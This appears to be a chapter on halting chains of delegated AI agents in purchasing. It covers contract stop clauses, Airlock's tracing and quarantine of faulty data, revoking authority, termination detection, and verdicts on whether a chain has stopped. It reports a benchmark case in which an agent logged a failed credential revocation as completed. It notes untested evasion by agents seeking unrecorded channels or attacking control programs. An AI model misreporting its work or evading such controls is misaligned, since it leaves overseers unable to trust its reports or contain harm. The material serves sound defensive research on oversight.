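A contract for agent services could combine the American duty to pass a stop on to subcontractors with the European emphasis on knowing who they are. The table compares these models with the agent protocols discussed earlier.

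| Term | Model in existing contracts and rules | What current agent protocols provide |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for stopping | US clauses require an immediate stop | A2A servers try to cancel; MCP servers only have to acknowledge the request |
| Duty to pass the stop on | US contractors must terminate their subcontracts | No such step in A2A's cancel operation |
| Limits on subcontracting | US contractors may place no further subcontracts for terminated work; EU financial firms get notice of changes | AP2 leaves delegation between shopping agents out of scope |
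| Report of existing commitments | US contractors submit inventories and settlement claims | AP2 has receipts for individual purchases, but no report on a whole chain |
| Who bears the cost | The US government pays for work done and for settling subcontracts | No rule in any of the three |

A protocol can carry a cancel request, but a legal duty to act on it has to come from a contract. Providers' standard terms are most likely to cover subcontracting in their data-protection sections. Under Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that processes personal data for a client needs the client's authorisation to use a subcontractor, must impose the same data-protection duties on the subcontractor, and remains liable if the subcontractor breaches them. These duties cover only the handling of personal data, so they wouldn't oblige anyone to cancel a lorry booking.

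The deadline should be a specific length of time, measured from when the notice arrives at a named address. An agent can place dozens of orders while two companies disagree about what "immediately" means, though the word is good enough between people who can telephone each other. A contract might allow 60 seconds to stop new orders and 15 minutes to report on existing ones. The contract should require the provider to answer even when it can't stop something, because the firm may still be able to contact the supplier itself.

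Deadlines add up along a chain. Suppose each of three companies takes two minutes to stop its own work before telling the next. The third company hears after four minutes and stops after six. If each company instead passes the message on within ten seconds while stopping its own work, the third hears within 20 seconds and stops within two minutes and 20 seconds. The contract should set separate deadlines for passing the message on and for stopping, and require the provider to include both in its subcontracts.

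The firm could limit subcontracting by setting an approved list of subcontractors and a maximum number of levels. The provider should record each subcontractor's name, emergency contact and booking reference before the subcontractor starts work. After a stop notice, the provider should not appoint new subcontractors unless the firm agrees that one is necessary to cancel or return something.

The report should list every order and booking that the provider made under the authority, with its amount, its current state and the deadline for cancelling it cheaply. The firm needs a rough version within minutes so it can chase the most urgent items. A corrected version can follow once suppliers have replied. The firm can't see inside the provider's systems, so even a careful report won't prove that everything has stopped.

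As a reasonable starting point, the firm pays for commitments the provider properly made before the notice arrived, and the provider pays for anything it starts after the deadline. Costs that arise between the two are negotiable, but if the provider has used the agreed time properly, the firm should probably pay them, because it accepted that delay when it signed. The contract should also cap the cancellation fees an agent can accept without approval, and state that a dispute over money doesn't postpone the stop.

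A large buyer could probably negotiate most of this. A small firm that signs up online will usually have to accept the provider's standard terms, so its best protection may be a low spending limit and a short-lived token.

### The delivery booking with a $400 fee

Item (e) is the delivery that the outside agent had already booked when the firm ordered the stop at 10:00. The agent still had authority when it made the booking, so the firm can't disown it. But the contract allows the firm to cancel the delivery for $400 without breach.

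The firm should send the delivery company a written instruction to cancel this booking and make no more under the $60,000 authority. It should also telephone, in case the agent can't cancel now that its token has been withdrawn. The firm needs the haulier's name and booking reference, and it should ask the haulier to confirm the cancellation. If the delivery company doesn't respond, the firm can warn the haulier itself, although the haulier may insist on hearing from whoever made the booking.

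Before paying the fee, the firm should check what the lorry was going to collect. If it was the equipment the firm paid $15,000 for at 09:58, the haulier may be able to find out whether the equipment exists. Collecting real equipment could be worth more than claiming a refund from a supplier that already has the money. But the firm shouldn't wait long if the fee will soon rise.

Suppose the haulier finds nothing to collect and confirms the cancellation at 10:30. The firm pays the $400, which reduces the unspent amount from $45,000 to $44,600. It can count on only $28,600 until it confirms that the delivery agent's $16,000 token no longer works. If the delivery agent had made the booking after the delivery company received the stop notice, the firm would have a good case for charging that company the $400.

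## Stopping one branch and leaving the rest running

The person at the firm ordered a stop because one supplier looked fraudulent. The order halted everything under the $60,000 authorisation, including any purchases unrelated to that supplier. A narrower stop would have spared those purchases but been riskier, because by 10:00 several agents may have read the supplier's quotation and begun to act on it.

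*From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes how a false claim spreads as other agents take it into their own context, reason from it and repeat it, until the whole group treats it as settled. Stopping the agent that made the mistake doesn't remove the claim from the agents that have already read it.

In *INFA-Guard*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps to deal with the agents that attackers have fooled as well as the attackers themselves. They let the attackers mislead a group of agents for one round before responding. When they dealt only with the attackers, attack success after three rounds was 11% higher for attacks on the agents' memory, and 30% higher for attacks through tools, than when they dealt with both. Their own method replaces the attackers and has a language model correct the fooled agents' replies, so that those agents can keep working. With GPT-4o-mini agents,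 it reduced the success rate of tool attacks from 67.5% to 2.1%, while an earlier method that cuts off flagged agents reduced it to 13.1%. The tests used standard datasets and didn't measure how many bad payments would have gone out.

*AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that broader shutdowns may cause more collateral damage. It notes that every level has both narrow and blunt switches. An operator can block one internet address or many, and disconnect one chip or a whole data centre. The guide advises looking for the least disruptive switch that will halt the incident, and knowing who controls it. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio says that a switch triggered too aggressively could disrupt businesses overnight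 and cause economic harm.

Neither source quantifies that harm, but it is easy to imagine in purchasing. A hospital's order for dressings might miss the last delivery before a weekend, or an insurance policy might lapse because the premium was in a queue halted over a suspicious invoice.

### Following bad data from agent to agent

Zhan and colleagues built Airlock to block every outside action that depends on a faulty output without disturbing work that never used that output. The system needs information about what each agent may do and what each agent has read.

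Permissions narrow as they pass down a tree, much as in Muruaga's rule, and each new agent also gets a time limit and a quota. A control program on each computer enforces these limits and keeps the credentials, so agents have to go through it to send messages or act on the outside world. If an agent tries to delegate work beyond its permissions, or overruns its time, the program raises an alert. In a test, the program caught 35 of 36 such faults, all within 0.65 seconds. It would miss an agent that bought from a fraudulent supplier within its permitted budget, so a person or another monitoring system has to raise that alert.

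The tree doesn't show how data travels. A price-comparison agent might save a quotation in a shared folder, where an ordering agent on a different branch reads it. So the control programs also log each message, each item an agent reads or writes, and each outside action. A central controller combines the logs into a graph of which agent used what. It also links successive turns of a conversation, because memory carries information between them.

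When an alert identifies a faulty output, the controller marks every agent that read it, then everything that later read those agents' work, and so on. Work that an agent wrote before reading the faulty output is unaffected, such as a budget file that the comparison agent wrote at 9:40 if it first read the false quotation at 9:50.

Unless an agent declares which inputs it used, Airlock assumes that it used everything it read. An agent may read something without using it, so Airlock can stop work that doesn't need stopping. In a trial with three coding agents revising a document, Airlock marked 11 of 22 entries on a shared board as affected by three pieces of text based on an out-of-date version.

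Airlock's default response is full quarantine. It pauses all affected agents, withdraws their power to take external actions, and holds their affected output and pending actions. Agents that never received the faulty data, directly or through other agents, keep running.

### Finding the cheapest stop that works in time

Full quarantine also stops useful things that an affected agent could safely go on doing. Airlock's other setting looks for a cheaper set of controls. It treats the running chain as a graph in which the nodes are agents and outside services, and each arrow is a message or action that hasn't happened yet. The task is to choose the controls that cost the least sound work and leave no route from the faulty data to anything the firm wants to protect:

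$$\min_{C \subseteq A} \sum_{a \in C} c(a) \quad \text{so that no path leads from } s \text{ to } t \text{ in } G \setminus \bigcup_{a \in C} \hat{R}(a)$$

Here $G$ is the graph, $s$ is the affected work, $t$ stands for the protected services, $A$ is the set of available controls and $c(a)$ is the cost of control $a$. Mathematicians call this a minimum-cut problem. $\hat{R}(a)$ contains only the arrows that the control can remove in time:

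$$\hat{R}(a) = \{e \in R(a) : t_{now} + \beta + L(\sigma(a)) < d(e)\}$$

$R(a)$ is everything the control would eventually remove, $\beta$ is the time allowed for planning, $L(\sigma(a))$ is the expected upper limit on the delay at the computer where the control acts, and $d(e)$ is the earliest time arrow $e$ could take effect. With its default settings of 0.05 seconds for planning and 0.4 seconds for delay, Airlock does not count a control as stopping anything due within 0.45 seconds.

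In this example, a chain has five nodes: a comparison agent (C) that has just read a fraudulent quotation, an ordering agent (O), a freight agent (F), the bank (B) and a haulier (H). C's comparison will reach O in 0.3 seconds and F in 2 seconds. O could tell F about the order after 4 seconds and pay the supplier after 5. F could book a lorry after 8 seconds. The firm wants to protect B and H. Losses below are measured in minutes of sound work.

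| Control | Arrows it would remove | Arrows it can remove in time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause C | C→O, C→F | C→F | 10 |
| Pause O | O→F, O→B | O→F, O→B | 60 |
| Withdraw O's permission to pay | O→B | O→B | 30 |
| Withdraw F's permission to book | F→H | F→H | 20 |
| Refuse all payments at the bank | O→B | O→B | 200 |

Pausing C isn't enough, because O will read the comparison before the pause takes effect and could then pay the supplier and pass the false details to F. If controls acted instantly, pausing C would work and would lose only 10 minutes. Of the stops that do work, withdrawing O's permission to pay and F's permission to book loses the least time, at 50 minutes. Pausing C and O, which is roughly what full quarantine would do, loses 70 minutes. Refusing all payments loses 200 minutes and still doesn't prevent the booking.

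All three agents keep running under the 50-minute solution. That is useful if O also answers questions from staff, although some of its answers may now be based on the false quotation.

The general problem is computationally hard because one control can affect several agents at once, as when they share a credential. A standard calculation gives the exact answer if each control acts on a single agent or service, and each larger control there does everything the smaller ones do. In the example, pausing O includes withdrawing its permission to pay. Building the graph and solving it took about a tenth of a second in the tests.

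Bad estimates of how much work a stop will lose can waste work but don't make the stop less safe. Airlock's default estimates had a correlation of only 0.13 with the work actually lost. For example, the estimated loss from withdrawing a permission from an idle agent was close to zero, even if the agent had tasks planned for later. When Zhan and colleagues recalculated the estimates afterwards to include the agent's expected future work, the correlation rose to 0.7.

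### Why Airlock fences first and releases later

Agents keep working while the controller calculates, and logs from different computers arrive at different times. The controller may think that F is unaffected when F read the comparison a moment ago. A release based on that picture could free F to book the lorry. Airlock therefore works in this order:

1. It applies the controls it has chosen and holds new actions from every agent that the faulty data could still reach. If the chosen controls might be too slow, it adds a wider temporary freeze.
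2. It waits until each computer confirms its controls, and until the controller has read that computer's log up to the confirmation. The controller then knows about anything that slipped through just beforehand.
3. It recalculates from the updated record and lifts a temporary hold only if the remaining controls still block every route. Permissions it has withdrawn stay withdrawn.

Zhan and colleagues prove that no affected action reaches a protected service after step 2 is complete, if the alert named the true source and every action passes through the gateways. In their main tests, step 2 took a median of 0.18 seconds and finished within 0.55 seconds in nine out of ten runs. An action can still take effect before step 2 finishes. If a computer doesn't answer, Airlock reports the outcome as undetermined and keeps all its holds.

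The holds on new actions were necessary. When the researchers applied them only to agents already known to be affected, and not to others the data could still reach, affected actions got through after step 2 in 31 of 400 simulated runs.

### The smart-home test

The researchers ran a smart-home service in which an assistant received a request every two seconds, about 30% of which switched a desk lamp. The assistant remembered earlier turns and worked from a schedule that a planning agent supplied at the start. A separate automation agent controlled two other devices without reading the schedule. The researchers put a false entry in the schedule and triggered an alert either before the assistant read the schedule or 15 seconds after it began serving users.

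By the later alert, 15 of the 81 tasks were already affected and 7 wrong lamp commands had gone through. Another 13 were still preventable, the first of them due 7.6 seconds later. These are medians over runs with no attempt at containment.

Clearing a queue would have done little to prevent those commands. Of the 76 preventable actions the researchers counted, agents had issued only one when the alert fired. The other 75 would come from work that hadn't yet run. In a purchasing chain, the payment queue could likewise be empty at 10:00 only because the agents are still reading the quotation.

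After the late alert, blocking the faulty schedule at its source let through all 13 wrong commands per run, the same as doing nothing. Cutting the planning agent's future connections still let through 11. Blocking every device command protected the lamp but also stopped the automation agent's 10 legitimate commands. Both Airlock settings blocked all the wrong lamp commands and kept all 10 legitimate ones.

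Neither setting repaired the assistant's memory, so it gave no correct answers after the late alert. Full quarantine stopped it from answering at all. The partial cut let through about 33 wrong answers per run because the researchers had chosen to protect only device commands. A firm whose staff act on an agent's answers would need to protect those answers too.

When the alert came early, the simplest control, blocking the schedule before the assistant read it, did best. It preserved all 45 correct answers, while each Airlock setting preserved an average of 9. Airlock blocked that first read in only one of five runs at each setting.

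### Comparison with A2A and LangGraph

For a broader comparison, Zhan and colleagues ran the same jobs with the stop controls built into A2A and LangGraph. Seven scripted agents carried out each job on three sites. Some runs contained a faulty output, and in others the affected agents also took undeclared actions and started new tasks. A run counted as clean if no affected action reached a protected service after the alert.

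| Control | Clean runs, faulty output | Clean runs, spreading fault | Sound work kept without redoing it (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A: cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 0 of 10 | 94% |
| A2A: block its output | 0 of 42 | 0 of 10 | 100% |
| A2A: cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 10 of 10 | 0% |
| LangGraph: block and resume | 6 of 18 | 3 of 6 | 68 points less than Airlock's cheaper cut |
| LangGraph: cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 6 of 6 | 0% |
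| LangGraph: return to an earlier checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 6 of 6 | 16% |
| Airlock: full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 10 of 10 | 83% |
| Airlock: cheaper cut | 42 of 42 | 10 of 10 | 100% |

After returning to a checkpoint, LangGraph eventually finished the sound work, but it repeated 25 outside actions along the way.

In this comparison, Airlock's selective cut kept 2.9 percentage points more work than full quarantine over 36 matched pairs, a difference that could easily be chance. In the researchers' main tests, it needed about twice as many control messages. It had a clear advantage only under the heaviest spread, where it kept all the sound work in ten runs and full quarantine kept 54%. In the main tests, a simpler version that held affected outputs and actions without pausing any agents also stopped every affected action. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from knowing which agents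 read what, and a firm could reasonably start with full quarantine.

The evidence for taking deadlines into account is thin. With a four-second delay added to control messages, a version that ignored deadlines let an action through in 1 of 12 runs, and the version that used them let none through. Delays do matter in practice, though, because even with none added, the slowest 1% of commands to the busiest site took about 2.3 seconds or more, and Airlock had planned for 0.4 seconds.

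The researchers also tested agents that ran on language models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. The agents prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a calendar that contained one false booking. In every run with the false booking, the model that read it accepted it. Neither Airlock setting let a wrong lamp command or announcement through after the alert. When the planning agent had read the false booking, full quarantine left all six of the users' questions unanswered, while the other setting let the assistant answer five correctly.

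### Limits of tracing

In most of these tests, the alert given to Airlock identified the true source. A real alert might identify only a symptom, such as a strange delivery address, and not the quotation it came from. In 36 runs, Airlock was given only a symptom. Each time, it ranked the symptom first and the true source second, and traced only from the first. This still contained the fault in 27 runs, because everything harmful lay further along the same path. It failed in all 9 runs of a job in which the source had also fed other branches. Tracing from every suspect would catch more, but would also stop more sound work.

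Airlock depends on complete mediation of data as well as actions. If an employee forwards the quotation to an agent by private email, or an outside company's agent reads it, the logs won't show that.

The tests also excluded agents that adapt to evade the system, such as by looking for unrecorded channels or attacking the control programs. They did include corrupted data and agents that exceeded their permissions, but a fraudster who knew how the firm's tracing worked might be harder to stop than either.

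The prototype doesn't yet scale to large chains. With 63 agents, the central controller fell so far behind in reading the logs that only 1 of 22 runs was clean. The controller never wrongly reported success or released a hold early, but many affected actions took effect before it detected them.

Cleaning up also needs a person who can declare corrected documents safe, because an agent that reads a faulty document to correct it becomes affected, and so does its correction.

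### When the authority is at fault

The same choice arises when a firm withdraws a permission and no data is faulty. Liu and colleagues give a rule for who should lose authority when someone withdraws a grant $e$ from a delegation graph $G$:

$$\text{reach}(G) \setminus \text{reach}(G \setminus \{e\})$$

The agents to stop are those that had a valid line of authority before the withdrawal and have none after it. In recorded LangGraph workflows, a rule that cut off every agent below the withdrawn grant also cut off at least one agent with another valid source of authority in all 320 cases where such an agent existed. A rule that applied only within one organisation missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where the loss of authority extended into another organisation.

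A firm that withdraws several grants should calculate the effect of all of them together. If an agent has two grants and the firm withdraws both, checking each one separately shows no loss, because the other grant still appears to be valid. The agent would then keep working with no authority at all. (The rule assumes that one surviving grant is enough, so it wouldn't suit purchases that need two approvals.)

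*Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) proposes a milder measure for when an agent may be compromised but the credentials are still valid. The agents below it keep their original grants, but a policy temporarily limits how they can use them, so they might still read catalogues but not pay. An alert lower down can also restrict the agents above, while unrelated branches keep their permissions. The paper works through examples but reports no experiments. The method follows delegation, so it wouldn't find an agent on another branch that had read the quotation in a shared folder.

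### Releasing part of the firm's stop

At 10:00 the person at the firm didn't know which purchases relied on the suspect supplier, so a broad stop was a sensible first step. If the firm's logs later show that the agent that drafted the $9,000 order had never read the supplier's quotation or anything based on it, the firm could approve that order under a new authority. It would leave the $12,000 payment cancelled if that payment relied on the quotation.

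The logs can't clear the outside delivery agent in the same way, because they don't show what it read on its own company's computers.

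## Establishing that the chain has stopped

Someone at the firm eventually has to say whether anything more can happen under the $60,000 authorisation. The first evidence is usually an acknowledgement of a cancel request, the issuer's notice that it has revoked a token, and a process monitor showing that a program has exited. All three can be accurate while a purchase is still in progress.

Zhu and Wang give a counterexample. In purchasing terms, it goes like this:

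- A worker program at another company acts under two separate authorities, A and B.
- A job under authority A asks a supplier to hold forty chairs. It also puts a message in a queue that will make the worker turn the hold into an order.
- The firm cancels the job, revokes the token that started it and sees the job's process exit.
- The worker takes the message from the queue and orders the chairs.

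The cancel reply applied only to the task, the revocation blocked only later uses of one token, and the exit ended only one program. None of these stopped the message that the queue had accepted before the stop, or prevented someone from confirming a hold with the supplier, which doesn't check the token again at that point.

*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers shutting down agents during tests, warns that stopping an agent could trigger further activity. This would happen, for example, if a monitoring program restarted any agent that exited. The paper also recommends keeping shutdown records where the agents can't change them.

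An agent's own report is even weaker evidence. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents, includes a case in which an agent had to revoke a credential. The revocation failed, but the agent followed an instruction that led it to record the job as completed in a file. Two other fields in that file read "access_failed" and "not_completed", so a program that checked only the completion field would have missed the failure. This is one staged case, so it doesn't show how often agents do this unprompted.

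### Detecting the end of a delegated job

Computer scientists have studied a version of this problem since the 1970s under the name *distributed termination detection*. In that version, many machines share a job and send each other messages. An idle machine starts work again only when a message reaches it, so the job is over when every machine is idle and no message is on its way.

Dijkstra and Scholten (1979) considered a job that starts at one machine, which delegates parts of it to others, which may delegate further. In their scheme, each machine eventually answers every message with a signal in the opposite direction. A machine keeps two numbers: $C$, the signals it still owes, and $D$, the signals that other machines owe it. It may send a signal only if

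$$C > 1 \quad \text{or} \quad (C = 1 \text{ and } D = 0)$$

and it must hold back its last signal while it still has messages to send. The last signal goes to the machine that first gave it work. An unbroken line of unanswered messages therefore always leads from the starting machine to every machine that is still involved. Once nobody owes the starting machine a signal, the whole job has ended, or in their words is "as dead as a doornail".

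In the earlier lorry example, the logistics agent reported its task as cancelled while the haulier's agent was still working. Under this rule, the logistics agent would have had $C = 1$ and $D = 1$, so it would have had to wait for the haulier's agent to answer before answering the orchestrator. But the rule works only if every company in the chain follows it.

Another approach is to count messages. *Algorithms for distributed termination detection* (Mattern, 1987) presented several ways to do this in networks where a message can take any finite time and may arrive out of order. The obvious method is to visit each machine in turn, check that it is idle, and count the messages it has sent and received. If the totals across all machines are equal, this suggests that nothing is in transit.

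That method can fail with only three agents, as a worked run by Fokkink, Karlos and Tatman (2026), in *A Fault-Tolerant Version of Safra’s Termination Detection Algorithm*, shows. In purchasing terms, an ordering agent sends a message to a freight agent and goes idle. The check begins while the message is still on its way:

| Event | Sent minus received since the last visit | Running total |
|---|---|---|
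| The check visits the orchestrator, which is idle | 0 | 0 |
| The check visits the freight agent, which is idle | 0 | 0 |
| The check visits the ordering agent, which is idle | 1 | 1 |
| The message reaches the freight agent, which wakes up and sends a message to the orchestrator | | 1 |
| The orchestrator receives that message and goes idle again | | 1 |
| The check returns to the orchestrator | −1 | 0 |

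The total is zero and every agent was idle when the check reached it, but the freight agent is now awake and could book a lorry. The second message overtook the check, so the check counted its arrival without counting its departure. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Shmuel Safra devised a remedy that marks any agent that receives a message. If the check meets a marked agent, it clears the mark and goes round again. The version by Fokkink and colleagues marks agents only when a message might have overtaken the check, which saves some rounds.

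These methods are easy to get wrong. Fokkink and colleagues found a subtle bug in their earlier algorithm when they used software to explore its possible states. They also corrected a published improvement that could signal termination too early.

If machines can crash, a surviving machine must also be able to detect with certainty which others have crashed, which is possible only if there is a known limit on how long messages take. It must then ignore messages from any machine it has identified as crashed. A supplier won't do this, because it will normally fill a valid order even if the buyer's server has failed since sending it.

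Zhu and Wang point out that purchasing authority needs a test other than idleness. Every program in a chain can be idle while a timer is set to reorder toner on Monday, and a program may be busy only because it is working for another department.

### Two empty queues

Checking each company separately can also miss an order in transit between them. Suppose the firm's outgoing queue releases an order at 10:00:01 and reports at 10:00:02 that it is empty. The supplier's incoming queue reports the same at 10:00:03. Both reports are accurate, but the order is still in transit and arrives at 10:00:04.

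The two reports would be the same if a fence had refused the order on the way. Nobody can tell these situations apart without a record of what happened to that order. Checking both queues again helps only if the firm knows the longest time an order can take to arrive.

Santos-Grueiro measured a related gap in NATS, the message-passing system. He had NATS deliver a message to an application, paused the application's work on it, and then deleted the stored messages. NATS reported zero stored, pending and unacknowledged messages. When he let the application continue, it published its result in all 30 trials. He then changed the procedure so that the deletion counted as complete only when the application had finished its work. No result appeared after that point in any of 30 trials, and all the work that should have finished did.

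### Retiring one numbered authority

Zhu and Wang's protocol asks whether one particular authority can still cause anything. It builds on the epoch numbers described earlier and has six steps:

1. The firm retires the authority in a central ledger by raising its number. Nobody can now issue, delegate or enlarge anything under the old number. In the same indivisible step, the ledger freezes a list of every place the authority could reach and a list of every message already sent under it.
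2. The firm's software identifies everything that depends on the old authority, including tasks, tokens, timers, queue entries and holds on goods.
3. Each provider on the list installs a fence, which refuses any later action under the old number. For each relevant action it accepted before the fence, it issues a receipt.
4. Every message on the frozen list gets exactly one recorded ending. The destination accepted it, a fence refused it, or it expired under a deadline that somebody enforces.
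5. Each provider signs a report that covers its part of the list, including its fence, its receipts, the messages it sent and received, and anything it couldn't establish.
6. A separate checker combines the reports and returns a verdict.

Steps 1 and 3 happen at different times. If the firm retires the authority at 10:00:00 and a supplier installs its fence at 10:00:05, the supplier could still accept an order at 10:00:02. The protocol allows this, but the order has to appear on a receipt. The supplier uses its own log to determine what came before the fence, so nobody has to compare the two companies' clocks.

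Step 4 uses the identity of each message, not just a total, because a lost message and a duplicated one could cancel out in the total. If a message was accepted, its record must also name the task or order it became at the destination, so the checker can confirm that somebody accounted for that task or order too.

A report counts only if everything it relies on happened before the provider signed it. A provider can't sign at 10:05 and collect the missing receipts afterwards. If the firm discovers at 10:20 that a second haulier also received the authority, it has to start again with a new list.

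### The three verdicts

The checker returns *stopped* only if every place on the list has reported, every fence is in place, every message has reached a final state and nothing under the old authority remains open. It returns *not stopped* if verified evidence shows that something is still active, such as an open queue entry or an order that a provider accepted after its fence was in place. If it has no such evidence but a report is missing, out of date or contradictory, it returns *cannot tell*.

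Evidence of a live item takes priority over missing evidence. If nine providers haven't replied and the tenth reports an open order, the verdict is "not stopped". This is more useful to the firm than an inconclusive verdict, because the firm has a specific order to cancel.

No timeout, repeated request, majority of favourable reports or assurance from an agent can change either of the other verdicts to "stopped". If a provider signs two contradictory versions of the same report, the verdict stays at "cannot tell" until the firm starts a new round, regardless of which version arrived last. Otherwise, reports can arrive late, twice or in any order without affecting the result.

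### What "stopped" covers

Quiescence, the state behind the verdict "stopped", has an exact definition in this protocol. Let $c$ be the moment when the firm retires authority $a$, and let $b_p$ be the moment when provider $p$ installs its fence. For every provider on the list,

$$c \prec b_p \quad \text{and} \quad k \prec_p b_p \ \text{ for every action } k \text{ that } p \text{ accepts under } a$$

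The symbol $\prec$ means "happens before", and $\prec_p$ means "comes earlier in $p$'s own log". Every such action that was still open at $c$, or that the provider accepted after $c$, must have a receipt and be unable to lead to further actions. Every task, token, timer or other item that depended on the authority must have ended, lost its power to act or moved to a different authority. Every message must also have an ending.

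The definition of "stopped" covers only what providers accept, so a lorry can still arrive after the verdict if the haulier accepted the booking before its fence. The verdict also doesn't mean that anyone has returned money. To find out what is still coming, the firm has to read the receipts.

Santos-Grueiro uses "quiescence" more strictly, to mean that no work already under way can take effect. He argues that firms often need only a weaker condition, *effect closure*, under which old work may finish as long as it can't produce a result the firm would reject. For instance, it could be harmless to leave an order running if it can go through only for the approved item at the approved price. When the supplier itself is the problem, the firm will want the stricter condition.

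### Work with a second authority

Shared agents are common enough to plan for. Liu and colleagues extracted 47 workflow graphs from 28 publicly available LangGraph applications, and 31 of the graphs contained at least one step with more than one parent. This shows that such software often isn't a simple tree, although the graphs trace how control passes between steps, not who authorised what.

For each piece of work, Zhu and Wang's protocol records every combination of authorities that would be enough to permit it, and which combination is in use. Suppose an order could go ahead under authority A or authority B, and the agent placed it under A. The protocol records $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ as the alternatives and $\{A\}$ as the one in use. If company rules instead require both approvals, the only combination is $\{A, B\}$, and retiring A ends the order's authority.

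If B alone is enough, the firm can move the order to B in what Zhu and Wang call a *rebind*. The rules are strict:

- B must be valid now, under its current number.
- The software must make a fresh permission decision under B.
- The order must stay exactly the same, with no extra goods and no higher limit.
- The switch must happen in one indivisible step, so that the order never has both authorities or neither.
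- The receipt for the switch works once, for that order only.

These rules prevent relabelling. An agent that changes "A" to "B" on an old order has no receipt, and the signed record still shows that the order depends on A. Work that grew out of the order doesn't move with it automatically, so a delivery booked for the goods needs its own switch or must be included in the order's switch.

In the invented example, the ordering agent serves two departments, and only the first department's authority is being withdrawn. The agent's program can keep running. Its orders for the second department carry that department's number, so the fences do not block them. The $9,000 draft carries the first department's number, so the firm's gate will refuse it no matter who submits it.

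Suppose the second department wants the equipment in that draft. If the firm's records show that the department's authority would have covered this exact order, the firm could transfer the draft to it. In the example, only the first authority covers the draft, so the second department has to approve and place its own order. This takes longer, but it means someone checks the supplier again.

If the firm later withdraws both departments' authority, it has to work out the effect of the two withdrawals together, as the previous section explained. Liu and colleagues tested 39,991 sets of withdrawals in random graphs and found that working out each withdrawal separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sets. The graphs had an unusually large number of shared agents, so the percentage in a real firm could be much lower.

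### The test suite

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 17 staged cases, and each ended with the result they had specified in advance. Five of the cases were the runs described earlier, in which a late action went through unless a fence was in place.

Two further cases tested whether the fence lasts. In one, the researchers restarted the ledger after the stop, and the software refused the action that followed. In the other, a second program had opened the ledger before the stop and tried to act afterwards on its old copy. The software refused this action too, because it made the program reload the ledger first.

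Six of the 17 cases ended as "stopped", three as "not stopped" and two as "cannot tell". In one of the stopped cases, the provider had accepted two actions before its fence, one of them after the firm had retired the authority. The verdict came only when both actions had receipts. Another stopped case moved work to a second authority. The remaining six of the 17 cases covered plain cancellation and attempts to break the rules, such as presenting only authority B for work that needed both A and B.

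The researchers also wrote a separate checker that shares no code with the system that runs the protocol. They gave it 44 altered records. In one, for example, they moved a message so that it appeared to be sent after the stop. They had recalculated the digital fingerprints that would normally reveal tampering, so the checker could detect an alteration only if the recorded events made no sense. It rejected all 44 records.

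This is good evidence that the program follows its own rules, and that the fence is what blocks the late action. It doesn't show much about live providers, because the suite contacted none. A real payment company may have no way to install a fence for one customer's authority. It may be unable to list everything it has accepted, or may take an hour to do so. The suite also can't reveal a route missing from the list, since the researchers wrote both the cases and the list.

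Santos-Grueiro's work with real software shows how easily that happens. His first model of Kafka treated the stop as complete once every server had applied the withdrawal. The model represented the servers' permission checks correctly, but it didn't cover writes from requests that had already passed those checks, which is how the late write described earlier got through. He then built a fence that also waits for earlier requests to finish, and no late write got through in 10 trials.

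Because of the waiting, the system handled 15% to 19% fewer requests with the complete fence in his test setup. But the fence waited only for work under the withdrawn permission. In four runs where he held an old request open for at least a second and a half, unrelated requests finished without waiting for it. A cruder version that blocked everything on the same server delayed all the unrelated requests.

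### Providers that give no evidence

Some providers can't give the checker any usable evidence. Suppose a haulier can't list the bookings it holds or refuse an old authority, sets no time limit on requests and never sends a final confirmation. Zhu and Wang prove that no checker can reliably tell whether such a provider has stopped.

The argument compares two situations that the firm cannot tell apart from anything it can observe. In the first, the haulier has no requests left from the firm. In the second, one delayed request is waiting in the haulier's system and will become a booking in an hour. A checker that answers "stopped" is wrong in the second situation, while one that never answers "stopped" fails to recognise the first. A cleverer checker would receive the same information, so it wouldn't help, and neither would guessing at random.

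The only safe answer is therefore "cannot tell", however long the firm waits, unless somebody enforces a time limit. Even then, the firm needs to know how far off the provider's clock might be.

A provider with only one useful feature may not be able to show that the chain has stopped. For example, a haulier that can list its current bookings but can't refuse new ones can show at 10:10 that nothing is booked, but a booking could still appear at 10:11.

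*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) applies a similar rule to tests of agents that act on remote or physical systems. If nobody can establish whether an action took effect, its status stays "Unknown". The test software must not record a success, or resend the action while it is unclear whether that would duplicate it.

Missing evidence is a problem even with well-documented software. Santos-Grueiro picked eight operations to test whether his analysis tool would return no verdict when it lacked information, and it returned none for seven of them. Because he picked the operations for this test, the result doesn't show how common the problem is, but they came from the same kinds of widely used systems he had been studying.

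A firm that deals with an opaque provider may still be able to establish that no more money can leave under the old authority, if all payments go through an account that the firm's bank can fence. This does not establish whether the haulier will send a lorry. The firm has to say so clearly, because a manager who reads "stopped" will probably assume that it covers the lorry as well.

### The example at 10:01, 10:10 and 11:05

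If by 10:01 the firm has retired the $60,000 authority, put a fence at its own gate, ended the ordering agent's work on the task and deleted the $9,000 draft, the verdict is still "not stopped", because the $12,000 payment is in the firm's queue. The gate should refuse the payment at 10:05, so the danger is small, but the firm knows the entry is still open. If someone had also deleted that entry, the verdict would be "cannot tell", because nobody has yet heard from the delivery company.

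At 10:10 the verdict is "cannot tell". This assumes that the gate refused the $12,000 payment and somebody removed it from the queue. It also assumes that the bank and the card issuer have confirmed that they will accept nothing more under this authority, and have supplied receipts for the $15,000 transfer and the $8,000 card authorisation. The bank and the card issuer accepted both before their fences, so neither amount affects the verdict, even though the merchant could still capture the $8,000. The verdict is "cannot tell" because the services that accept the delivery agent's token haven't confirmed that they now refuse it, although the token's issuer has withdrawn the grant. If a haulier reported that it had taken a new booking with the token at 10:07, the verdict would go back to "not stopped".

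By 11:05 the token has expired, the merchant has reversed the card authorisation and the haulier has cancelled the original delivery. The verdict is "stopped" if all of the following are true:

- Every service that accepts the token enforces its expiry, and none of their clocks is more than five minutes slow.
- The delivery agent couldn't renew the token after 10:00, and hadn't exchanged it for one that lasts longer.
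- Each service has reported every request it accepted with the token before 11:00, including any that are waiting in a queue.
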